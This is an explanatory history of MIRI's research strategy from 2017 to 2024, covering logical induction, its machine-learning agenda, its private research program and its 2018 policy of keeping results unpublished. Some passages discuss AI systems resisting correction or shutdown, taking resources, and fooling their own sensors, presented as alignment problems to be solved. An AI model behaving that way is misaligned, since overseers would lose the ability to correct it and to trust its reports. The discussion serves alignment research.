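# MIRI's move from private alignment research to public advocacy, 2017–2024

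## MIRI and its research before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human artificial intelligence. For years its main work was mathematical research on how to make such systems safe. Between 2017 and 2024, MIRI started a new and mostly confidential research program, lost hope in it, and made policy and public communication its first priority. By 2024 it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward the kind of AI it had once set out to build.

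Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in risks to humanity's survival and of people interested in reasoning better in general. Luke Muehlhauser led the institute when it changed course again in 2013. Nate Soares succeeded him as executive director in 2015 and wrote that he expected the biggest change under him to be more engagement with mainstream academia. Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer by 2016, became chief executive in 2023.

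### The turn to mathematics in 2013

By early 2013 the institute had recently taken its present name and given up all its work except research. Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and a separate organization had taken over its rationality training. MIRI (2013) said it was cutting public outreach because more of it might not add much, and because more prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work.

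In its research, MIRI chose mathematics over "strategic research", meaning work on how AI is likely to develop and which interventions would help. It saw some value in strategic research but thought that very few people could do it well, whereas Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side. A mathematician can also work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

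According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the change produced roughly as much public technical research in 2013 alone as in all earlier years together. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the course and left most outreach to others. MIRI reversed these priorities ten years later. Its 2013 case against outreach was about who was best placed to do it and how much additional outreach would help, and MIRI did not argue that public opinion was unimportant.

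### Alignment and agent foundations

Alignment is the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue what its builders intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable system with almost any goal therefore has an incentive, even without malice, to take resources that people are using. It also has an incentive to resist correction, because a corrected version would no longer pursue its current goal. Builders who get the goal slightly wrong may be unable to fix it.

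To show the limits of testing, Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which a search algorithm was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. They argue that a much more intelligent system would find stranger solutions, so its builders need to understand why it will behave well outside the tests.

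Their model for that understanding comes from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: search the whole tree of moves and replies, working backwards from the end. Nobody can search the full tree, but it tells a programmer what a practical chess program is trying to approximate. MIRI wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general. This research, which it called agent foundations, asked how an idealized agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, how it should reason about a successor smarter than itself, and how it could accept correction. (MIRI later called such work "deconfusion", and kept a team on it until June 2024.)

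Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria: progress was already possible, few others were working on them, solving them would serve alignment rather than AI in general, and leaving them to the AI systems themselves would be risky. They granted that practice has often come before theory in the history of technology, but argued that this order is too dangerous where mistakes can cost lives. They also expected the work to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred, though this doesn't mean they expected to finish it in ten.

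### Logical induction

The best-known product of the agenda concerns uncertainty about mathematics. A person who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7, but standard probability theory forbids this. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes, in effect, that the reasoner has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

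No real machine has time to derive every consequence of what it knows, so any system that predicts what a plan will lead to, or what a piece of software will do, is partly guessing. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could justify trusting such a system without a theory of what makes a guess good.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a partial solution to the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. It uses an imaginary stock market in which each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone may buy or sell that share, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. As a slow process produces proofs, traders look for mispriced shares. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader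 can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The condition covers every trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which means, roughly, that the computing time does not grow explosively as the days go by.

Suppose the market prices "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents each, for one program after another. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot output both. The trader could repeat this forever and earn unlimited money, so a logical inductor cannot keep setting such prices, even for programs it has not had time to run. Similarly, if the market kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell every time and pay out a dollar only about one time in ten. The price has to drift toward 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the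 digits.

Logical inductors can also price statements about their own prices, such as a statement that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; if it is 60 cents, the statement is false and they should sell. Prices on such statements end up extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can tell whether they are above or below it. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs over their present ones. MIRI cared about this because a system that improves itself has to rely on reasoning it cannot check in advance.

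According to *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of logical induction, its researchers already had simple algorithms for recognizing patterns in what is provable, and others for recognizing statistical regularities such as those in π, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while looking for an algorithm that could do both. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had described an ideal method for learning from observation, but no computer can run it, and it doesn't handle uncertainty about mathematics. Logical induction does handle this uncertainty, and a computer could run it in principle. In practice it is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and it provides no way to choose what to think about.

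MIRI still counted logical induction as progress, by a standard it had set in advance. In an online question session that October (MIRI 2016), Soares said he had named five large open problems the year before and had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He thought logical induction was serious progress on two, maybe three. While fundraising that autumn, MIRI also described a "very ambitious" benchmark, a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that stands outside its environment. "Naturalizing" it means putting the agent inside the world it reasons about.

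The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had commissioned reviews of some of the papers that led up to the result. The reviewers found the papers unimpressive and doubted that the agenda would help with alignment. MIRI reported in its October newsletter that the funder had still given it a one-year grant of $500,000. In the comments on the fundraising case, one critic found it worrying that an adviser who knew MIRI well had spent over a hundred hours on its work and come away unconvinced. He thought "MIRI not doing that much good research" was a better explanation than a failure to communicate. Soares conceded that the proofs in the reviewed papers were easy (one took less than a week) but said the hard part had been finding the right question.

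MIRI and the reviewers may both have had a point. Such an insight is hard for outsiders to judge, so the reviews should count for somewhat less, but that does not justify taking MIRI's word instead. The logical induction paper was stronger evidence than MIRI's earlier papers that the group could do original mathematics. It was still unclear whether the mathematics would make any AI system safer, so the reviewers' doubts about that remained.

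### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

In May 2016, MIRI announced that half its research staff, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on alignment for systems like the machine learning systems of the time, which learn from data instead of following rules written by people (MIRI, 2016). Recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be powerful and general. MIRI wanted to know what would follow if similar techniques produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

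The focus was on AI that carries out limited tasks, as opposed to AI that reshapes the world according to some long-term goal. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, divided the difficulty into choosing the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is not quite right. MIRI's examples for the eight problems were homely:

- A classifier has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty scenes only on sunny ones. It should ask its operators about a tank in sunshine.
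- A system that writes stories should report what its judges need to know, such as whether it copied the plot.
- A system that imitates people should imitate all of what they do, including whatever an automated checker would miss.
- A machine that has learned from a hundred burritos should make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that are cheap and technically count.
- A system told to put a strawberry in the room should do so, and not fool its own sensors.
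- A system that builds a house should not tear down the neighbors' for materials.
- It should be possible to tell a system not to try too hard.
- A system should have no incentive to prevent, or to cause, its own shutdown.

MIRI's July announcement, *New paper* (2016), said the new agenda was for scenarios in which advanced AI was fairly near and descended from current methods, while the agent foundations agenda made no assumptions about when or how it would come. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put the assumption more bluntly in their slides for an August workshop, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), writing that AGI might arrive soon. In MIRI's question session, Soares attributed the split between the agendas to new researchers with their own views of the problem, rather than to a change of strategy. MIRI also wanted to draw more machine-learning researchers into alignment,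 according to its August strategy post.

### Four questions for each decision

Asking the same four questions about each decision MIRI made from 2017 on makes it harder to portray every step as inevitable, or every step as an excuse.

1. What did MIRI say it believed at the time?
2. What unstated premise does the action need?
3. Would another action have followed equally well?
4. Was the belief on record before the decision, or did MIRI state it only afterwards?

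None of them addresses whether the belief was true, which is a separate question from whether the decision followed from it.

MIRI said nobody knew how long it would be until AGI, and its fundraising case allowed for 15 years or 150. It was also relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced systems without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time. Under its 2016 agenda, MIRI planned to spend half its effort on systems resembling that machine learning. In doing so, it also assumed that useful theory about such systems was possible early and could arrive in time. MIRI partly acknowledged that this was uncertain, since the May announcement listed the tractability of such work (how likely further effort was to succeed) among the things it hoped to find out.

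Wide uncertainty about timelines supports some hedge but does not determine its size. Assigning a quarter or three quarters of the staff would have fitted the same beliefs about as well as an even split. Soares's remark about new researchers probably explains the even split better than any forecast does. Agnosticism about timelines goes back to the 2014 agenda, and the point about deep learning came with the announcement itself. Taylor's argument that early-AGI scenarios deserve extra attention, because less safety research will exist if they come true, is on record from October. It is a decent argument but weak evidence of what motivated anyone in May.

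The fourth question will be harder to answer for later decisions, because some of MIRI's thinking was already unpublished. Asked that autumn about research for less hopeful scenarios, Soares conceded that MIRI's public output lagged behind its private work. But in MIRI's question session, two researchers said what would change their minds. Soares said he would lose confidence in MIRI if its research path proved doomed and its skills were not worth redirecting, which left open the possibility of MIRI using those skills for other work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he would probably do something different if MIRI's research was moving too slowly, steering academia and industry toward alignment looked too difficult, and the time left before "game-changing AI" was short enough.

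## Shorter timelines and the new research program of 2017

In April 2017, MIRI's senior staff reported a change of mind about timelines, meaning estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), they now thought short timelines likelier than before, for reasons that included these:

- AI research had become visibly exciting and well funded, which would probably draw more talented people into it.
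- AGI was now the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and FAIR (Facebook's AI laboratory), and more researchers were open to thinking about general intelligence.
- Groups associated with AGI showed much clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest.

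MIRI's staff saw AlphaGo as an application of existing techniques with a lot of computing power, not as a large conceptual advance. They were struck by how few obstacles those techniques had met in a game that relies so heavily on pattern recognition, and they therefore lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other domains.

Money, talent and attention show how much effort will go into AGI, but only AlphaGo is evidence of how difficult AGI is to build. Even that evidence is limited, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Soares (2018) himself later used AlphaGo as an example of a system that reasons about a simple abstract environment rather than the whole world.

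The change of mind was also fairly small. On average, MIRI's researchers gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed about timelines, and their pooled estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035. MIRI published no percentages, but a rise from 25% to 35% would fit these descriptions, as would a rise from 40% to 50%.

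At least part of the shift had happened a year earlier. Jessica Taylor, who led the 2016 machine-learning agenda (abbreviated AAMLS), recalled in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017) that some researchers had moved toward shorter timelines around March 2016. In its August 2016 workshop slides, MIRI listed AGI within 20 years as a possibility worth focusing on. The belief was on record before MIRI announced the new program, which is evidence against the suspicion that MIRI invented it to justify the program.

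### Two consequences for strategy

If AGI comes soon, few important new organizations will have time to enter the field, and those already in it will have more influence. MIRI therefore paid more attention to its relations with the leading groups. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) still planned more workshops for a wide range of academic audiences. For 2017, it mainly wanted to compare its view of the problem with those of OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Open Philanthropy Project. It was also collaborating with DeepMind on a research project.

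This step follows naturally from the belief, but it had other causes. MIRI had already cut back its outreach to AI researchers in general after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from Google and OpenAI, came out in 2016.

Shorter timelines also changed MIRI's research plans. If AGI arrives sooner, slow lines of work are less likely to pay off in time, and AGI is more likely to resemble present-day machine learning because there is less time for something else to replace it. MIRI planned to spend the year on "very preliminary and exploratory" new directions and kept them private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid hastening AGI. Soares handed most of his management duties to Malo Bourgon to free up time for research.

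MIRI added that it had already been moving in both directions "for various reasons" and was now moving faster and with more confidence. That makes it harder to tell how much of the new program was due to the change in timelines.

### Soares's forecasts

The April update also contained forecasts. Soares had been rating MIRI's progress in five areas from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"), and comparing the ratings with his expectations. The areas included Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about a smarter agent, and error tolerance, which means keeping a system safe and correctable when its designers have made mistakes.

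Each cell below gives the forecast, then the result. The forecasts and earlier results come from the April update, and the 2017 results from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
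| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

MIRI gave these grades to its own work. Each grade depends on the year's largest result, so three "limited" results do not add up to a "modest" one.

Soares expected MIRI to make less progress in 2017 than in 2016 in three areas and about the same in the other two. MIRI said the forecasts reflected both how hard each problem was and how many people would be working on it, so a low forecast may only mean that few people would be working on a problem. The ratings also exclude research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. They don't show how tractable Soares thought the new directions were, or that he was pessimistic about alignment in general.

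MIRI counted most of its work on the machine-learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. Soares, MIRI's executive director, had forecast modest progress in both for 2016, but progress was rated a 1 and a 2. On March 21, 2017, less than a year after MIRI had assigned half its research effort to the agenda, he forecast a 1 in each, meaning very little public progress.

His record on Vingean reflection is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single number. He forecast a 1 for both 2016 and 2017, and progress rated a 4 each year. In 2016 he had doubted that any easy results were left, because MIRI had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since late 2012. Most of the 2016 progress came from probabilistic methods such as those behind logical induction.

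Scott Garrabrant took over the forecasts in 2018 and merged most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into one category. As MIRI pointed out, the merger makes the 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### The end of the machine-learning agenda

Explaining why she stopped working on the agenda, Taylor said she had made some progress on getting a classifier to notice ambiguous cases, but in retrospect that line of thought looked to her like a dead end. On many of the other problems, she and her colleagues had gained a slightly better but still vague understanding, which had led to no concrete progress.

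She thought the main reason was how they had chosen the problems. They listed a problem if it seemed important and a solution seemed plausible. Often they thought a solution plausible because an existing method was flawed and people somehow manage to do better. Researchers in agent foundations had started from a stronger intuition that their problems must have solutions. Before anyone found logical induction, for example, a researcher could already suspect that some method would give sensible probabilities in the long run.

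The problems also suited the team badly. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, but for many of these problems nobody could say what a theoretical solution would look like. It isn't clear, for instance, that any mathematical statement captures the difference between putting a strawberry in the room and fooling the sensors, so there is nothing definite to prove. Taylor came to believe that such problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, and that formalizing current ways of thinking about them would fail because the thinking was confused.

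While she was officially in charge, Taylor worked mostly on other things: the logical induction paper, the disagreements between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a problem about induction, and strategy. She thought this was mostly the right use of her time, but conceded that it had made "the official story somewhat misleading". The official story mattered to at least one funder. In explaining its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy cited some staff members' new focus on machine learning as a reason MIRI's research might improve.

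MIRI's own, shorter account broadly matches hers. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) called the problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers who had worked on them left on good terms for other projects, and their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less that year than it had projected.

In 2017, MIRI cut back work on the agenda because it was not going well, even though MIRI considered the agenda's scenario, an early AGI descended from current methods, more likely than before. That is a respectable reason to stop, but it does not explain why MIRI expected more from the research that replaced it.

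### The 2017 research directions

MIRI never published the technical details of the new program. Soares gave the fullest public description in 2018, when he wrote that the program grew out of separate ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning.

A neural network contains very many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a programmer defines a measure of error, such as how often the network mislabels a picture. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Each step changes w to w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L(w) is the error, ∇L(w) is its slope and η sets the size of the step.

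The procedure is easy to follow with a single weight. Suppose the error is (w − 3)² and w starts at 0, where the slope is −6. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The slope is then −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. The procedure is the same with millions of weights, but the person running it no longer knows what any particular weight is for. The network does well on the chosen measure through a process that nobody designed or can easily read.

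Soares listed three themes:

- *New foundations for optimization.* MIRI wanted methods as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easy to align from the start. They did not have to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares said they would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon".
- *Transparent parts of cognition.* MIRI hoped to find pieces of thinking that people could understand as thinking. It did not want to go back to the older style of AI, in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand, or to ignore the kind of processing that has no such readable symbols.
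- *Experiments on deeper alignment problems.* MIRI wanted to test some specific problems in software that were deeper than those anyone had tested that way before.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that assigns a type to every expression, such as "whole number" or "function from texts to whole numbers". A program whose types do not match will not run. Type theory, the mathematics behind such languages, also allows a type to express a logical statement, so that a program of that type is a proof of the statement. A researcher who formulates an idea this way can quickly check whether it is consistent. Soares hoped the work might help answer questions such as whether there is a way, without loopholes, to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

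Although the program involved software, it overlapped with agent foundations. Its aim was still what MIRI called deconfusion, or making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. Soares told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. He also reported stumbling on a solution to the original form of an agent foundations problem while working mainly on the new directions.

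Earlier, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Now it believed that good engineers could contribute without sharing its research taste so closely. In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It had earlier planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 research staff.

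MIRI's fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million, twice its highest target. Over the whole of 2017, MIRI raised $5.8 million, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the year's total.

The change in timelines appears to have been only one of several causes of the new research program. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015. Soares traced at least one of the directions largely to approaches he had been considering that year. MIRI was also saying in 2015 that it would like to run several research programs once it could afford a larger team, and by August 2016 it was advertising for a type theorist. Shorter timelines made the program more urgent, but its ideas predated the change, and the funding would have been a good reason to expand even without it.

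### Why MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent

MIRI's choice of research looks odd given its forecast. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from something like gradient descent, as MIRI itself said. The natural response would be to study how to align systems trained that way, but MIRI looked for a different way to build them.

Its main reason was the opacity of current systems. Soares thought that even major progress in making them more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". He gave the example of evolution, which selected genes for how well they spread but produced human brains that want other things, such as ice cream and birth control. Gradient descent might likewise select for one goal and produce a system that pursues another. If the developers can't see which goal it pursues, good behavior in training is weak evidence that they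 got the right one.

The fundraising post fits this reason into a longer chain, which MIRI built by starting from a good outcome and asking at each step what would most likely have led to it:

1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to work out what such a future is.
3. For that, the immediate danger from AGI and other technologies has to end.
4. Some new technology ends it.
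5. AGI systems that carry out limited tasks help to develop this technology.
6. These systems are aligned and no more capable than the job requires.
7. The project that builds them has a large lead over its rivals, takes safety very seriously, and understands what each part of its system is doing.
8. Leading researchers have deliberately steered toward kinds of AGI that allow such understanding.

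MIRI placed its own research at the last step. It did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them "without long, multi-year delays", so it thought they would have to choose the right kind early.

This largely resolves the conflict. If systems like today's can't be aligned in time, a higher chance that AGI will resemble them is a reason to look for something else quickly. Soares wanted to work out the concepts and pass them on to whoever needed them before AGI arrived, which didn't require MIRI to build a competitor to deep learning. By MIRI's own pooled estimate, there was also a good chance that AGI would not arrive until after 2035.

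But this argument depends almost entirely on the premise about opacity and very little on the change in timelines. MIRI had held a version of that premise since at least 2016, and it would justify the same research even if AGI were fifty years away. A longer timeline would in fact strengthen the case, because there would be more time to find new foundations and persuade others to use them. Shorter timelines explain MIRI's hurry and help explain why it valued work that engineers could speed up, but they don't explain why it chose this direction of research.

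Shorter timelines also make the plan harder to carry out. Developers who are close to AGI with one method have little reason to switch to another, especially one that performs worse on everything they can measure. Soares admitted that MIRI's progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to back them up. Closer ties with the leading laboratories, the other half of MIRI's 2017 strategy, would have helped here, but good relations are a weak reason to expect a laboratory to change how it builds its main product.

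Soares came close to stating the objection himself. If deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, he wrote, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from "its direct applicability to deep-learning-based systems". In a footnote, he allowed that the easiest route to an AGI that people can align might run through descendants of deep learning. He was discussing whether to publish research, but the point applies equally to choosing what to research. In the scenarios that MIRI had just judged more likely, the new foundations would have mattered mainly for what they taught people about deep learning.

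The decision was therefore consistent with MIRI's beliefs but did not follow from them. Someone with the same beliefs could have tried to make trained networks less opaque, which would also have contributed to the understanding needed for step 7. Given MIRI's warning about multi-year delays, they could also have tried to secure such a delay. In 2017, MIRI expected the extra time to come from a single careful project's head start, and its chain of steps included no rules to slow everyone else down.

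## The case for keeping research private, 2018

MIRI had kept the 2017 research directions private from the start. On November 22, 2018, it announced that most of its results would stay inside the organization "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". It called the policy *nondisclosed-by-default* and expected to release a result mainly when it saw a specific benefit for safety.

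Computer scientists usually post their papers online, even before peer review. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent AI research organization to stop publishing all its findings openly. OpenAI had similar worries and had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the effects of doing this.

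MIRI still published some of its work. In its newsletter four days later, MIRI (2018) presented *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI intended the series as the new introduction to agent foundations.

MIRI gave its reasons for the policy in a long update that Soares signed and several staff members wrote together. He said he was trying to convey what he believed and not necessarily why, and he didn't claim that his reasons would lead any rational person to the same policy. The update therefore leaves out some steps in the argument.

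### What MIRI meant by deconfusion

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, told Soares that without the idea of deconfusion she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". She described a small group that kept to itself and studied basic concepts while larger and richer organizations were discussing AI safety. It had been thrilled by logical induction, which involved no practical engineering, and had anxiously checked that the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it. When she considered MIRI's work as deconfusion, she thought it was taking "a straight shot at what looks like the critical thing".

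Soares illustrated the idea with his own confusion about infinity at age ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, even though he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since then.

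Cantor compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight items to the list 1, 2, 3, … does not make it larger in this sense, because you can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number with the one eight places further on. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. If you remove every number above 8 from the list, eight numbers remain. If you remove every even number, infinitely many remain, though you have removed an infinite collection both times. This is why you can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation.

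The example also shows that people can learn a clear concept that they could never have found themselves. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena by intuition, but he could pass that intuition on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read the work and, as Soares tells it, expressed those pages "in three lines". Other researchers could then share the understanding, and the field grew quickly.

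Soares thought alignment still needed someone to clarify its basic concepts, as Maxwell had done for electromagnetism. For example, some of its difficulties seemed to arise only when an AI system reasoned about the real world and not just about a Go board, but he could not say what reasoning about the real world involved. It couldn't require knowledge of physics, because ancient humans reasoned well without any. It might require a small model of the whole of reality, but he could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count as such a model when a chessboard would not. He suspected that the questions themselves were confused.

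He had the same trouble with "optimization" and with "aiming" an optimizer at a task. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so he didn't think developers needed clear versions of these concepts to reach AGI. They might reach it before anyone could state the alignment problem precisely.

### The argument for privacy

Soares did not set his case out as a list of premises, but it comes to roughly this:

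1. AGI is likely to cause a catastrophe if people build it with methods they can't understand.
2. To align it, developers will need concepts that nobody has yet.
3. MIRI has a realistic chance of finding enough of those concepts in time, if it hurries.
4. Its researchers will find them sooner if they don't have to share unfinished work.
5. Other people lose little in the meantime, because unfinished work is of little use to them.
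6. Some of the results might speed up AGI, and it is very hard to tell in advance which ones.
7. MIRI can release results later, when it understands them better.

MIRI wanted to work quickly because it didn't know how long humanity had, and many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. Explaining research takes time away from doing it, and Soares also expected researchers to work faster if they felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

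Nate Soares doubted that outside researchers would gain much from reading MIRI's work. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and MIRI hadn't intended them to. MIRI valued it as a step toward understanding uncertainty about mathematics. Soares knew of no AI venue where researchers could publish a paper just to report that they were slightly less confused than before, and such insights tend to sound obvious once stated. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose, and he concluded that they weren't getting much from his "ramblings" anyway. He compared them to physicists, most of whom didn't need to read Faraday's journal because they could wait for Maxwell's theory.

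Focus was a smaller reason for privacy. Early work in a new science has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into the language everyone else uses. Soares added that many startup founders find it helpful to work in secret at first.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

The worry about speeding up AGI was about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. Soares used two examples from mathematics to show why an alignment result might or might not contribute to capabilities research.

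Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so calculations can pick up small errors. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For a number known only to lie between 1.99 and 2.01, a program working to two decimal places would report that the square root lies between 1.41 and 1.42. Inventing such a method takes careful thought, but the method doesn't make calculations faster. People use it to be sure that the error is no larger than they assume. Soares thought that if MIRI's results were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, especially once they were easy to explain.

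Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in its terms, even though a programmer can build a system that recognizes cats in photographs while hardly thinking about probability. A theory of optimizers that people can align might likewise help researchers find new ways to build powerful ones. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which ideas an insight would lead to, sometimes five or ten years later, so he wanted MIRI to be conservative about releasing results and to accept delays, possibly very long ones.

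This uncertainty was also affecting the research itself. According to Soares, many of MIRI's researchers, including him, flinched away from ideas whose risks they had not thought through. Thinking them through took a lot of effort, so they usually had not done it. Someone who works in public is in effect looking only for ideas that are fine to share with everybody, and so passes over many that are "only probably safe". He feared that these might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

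MIRI had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everybody knew that no idea would leave without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming further there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and work out later whether it was safe to publish. Soares said this had helped even when the fears about publishing turned out to be paranoid or silly.

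In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the update, David Manheim wrote that people who work on biological threats avoid discussing some kinds of prevention in public because it might give bad actors ideas. He added that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

Avoiding self-censorship is probably the best of MIRI's reasons, because it holds even if the fear about capabilities is wrong, as long as researchers have that fear and it narrows their thinking. However, the evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions. A retreat also removes ordinary distractions, and people can feel freer without getting better results. MIRI published no comparison of the results.

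### The costs, and why MIRI now accepted them

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and, with fewer trial collaborations, harder to judge them.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outsiders.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support.
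- Keeping secrets would itself cause social friction and administrative work.

MIRI meant to make up for some of the damage to recruiting. It was running workshops for computer scientists, and that summer it had taken 30 fellows and six interns. Soares was not very worried about helping other researchers less, since he thought they got very little from MIRI's unfinished work. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full, but he still predicted that the policy would speed up its research considerably on balance.

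These drawbacks were also why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. Soares said two changes had made it workable. First, money had become less of a bottleneck, though it still was one to some extent. (The fundraiser MIRI opened four days after the announcement raised $946,981, meeting its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million.) Second, outreach felt less like MIRI's comparative advantage than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers and people worried about AI risk had met to discuss safety.

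Both changes help explain the timing of MIRI's decision to keep research private. An organization that depends on small donations and hopes to persuade a skeptical profession has to publish its research. MIRI had just had its best fundraising year and no longer saw persuasion as its job, so it needed less of the attention that publishing brings.

### MIRI's position on outreach in 2018

Soares said MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress on the core problems of alignment, not to shift the field of machine learning or influence anyone. He agreed that well-targeted outreach could be highly valuable, but he believed that attempts at outreach, influence and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity worldwide that was motivated by concern about AGI. He therefore thought MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem, which he also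 thought it was better at.

He defined his majority broadly, including people who worked on technical problems but had chosen them partly to strengthen the field and draw others in. He named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top researcher who, like MIRI, was tackling the core problem directly.

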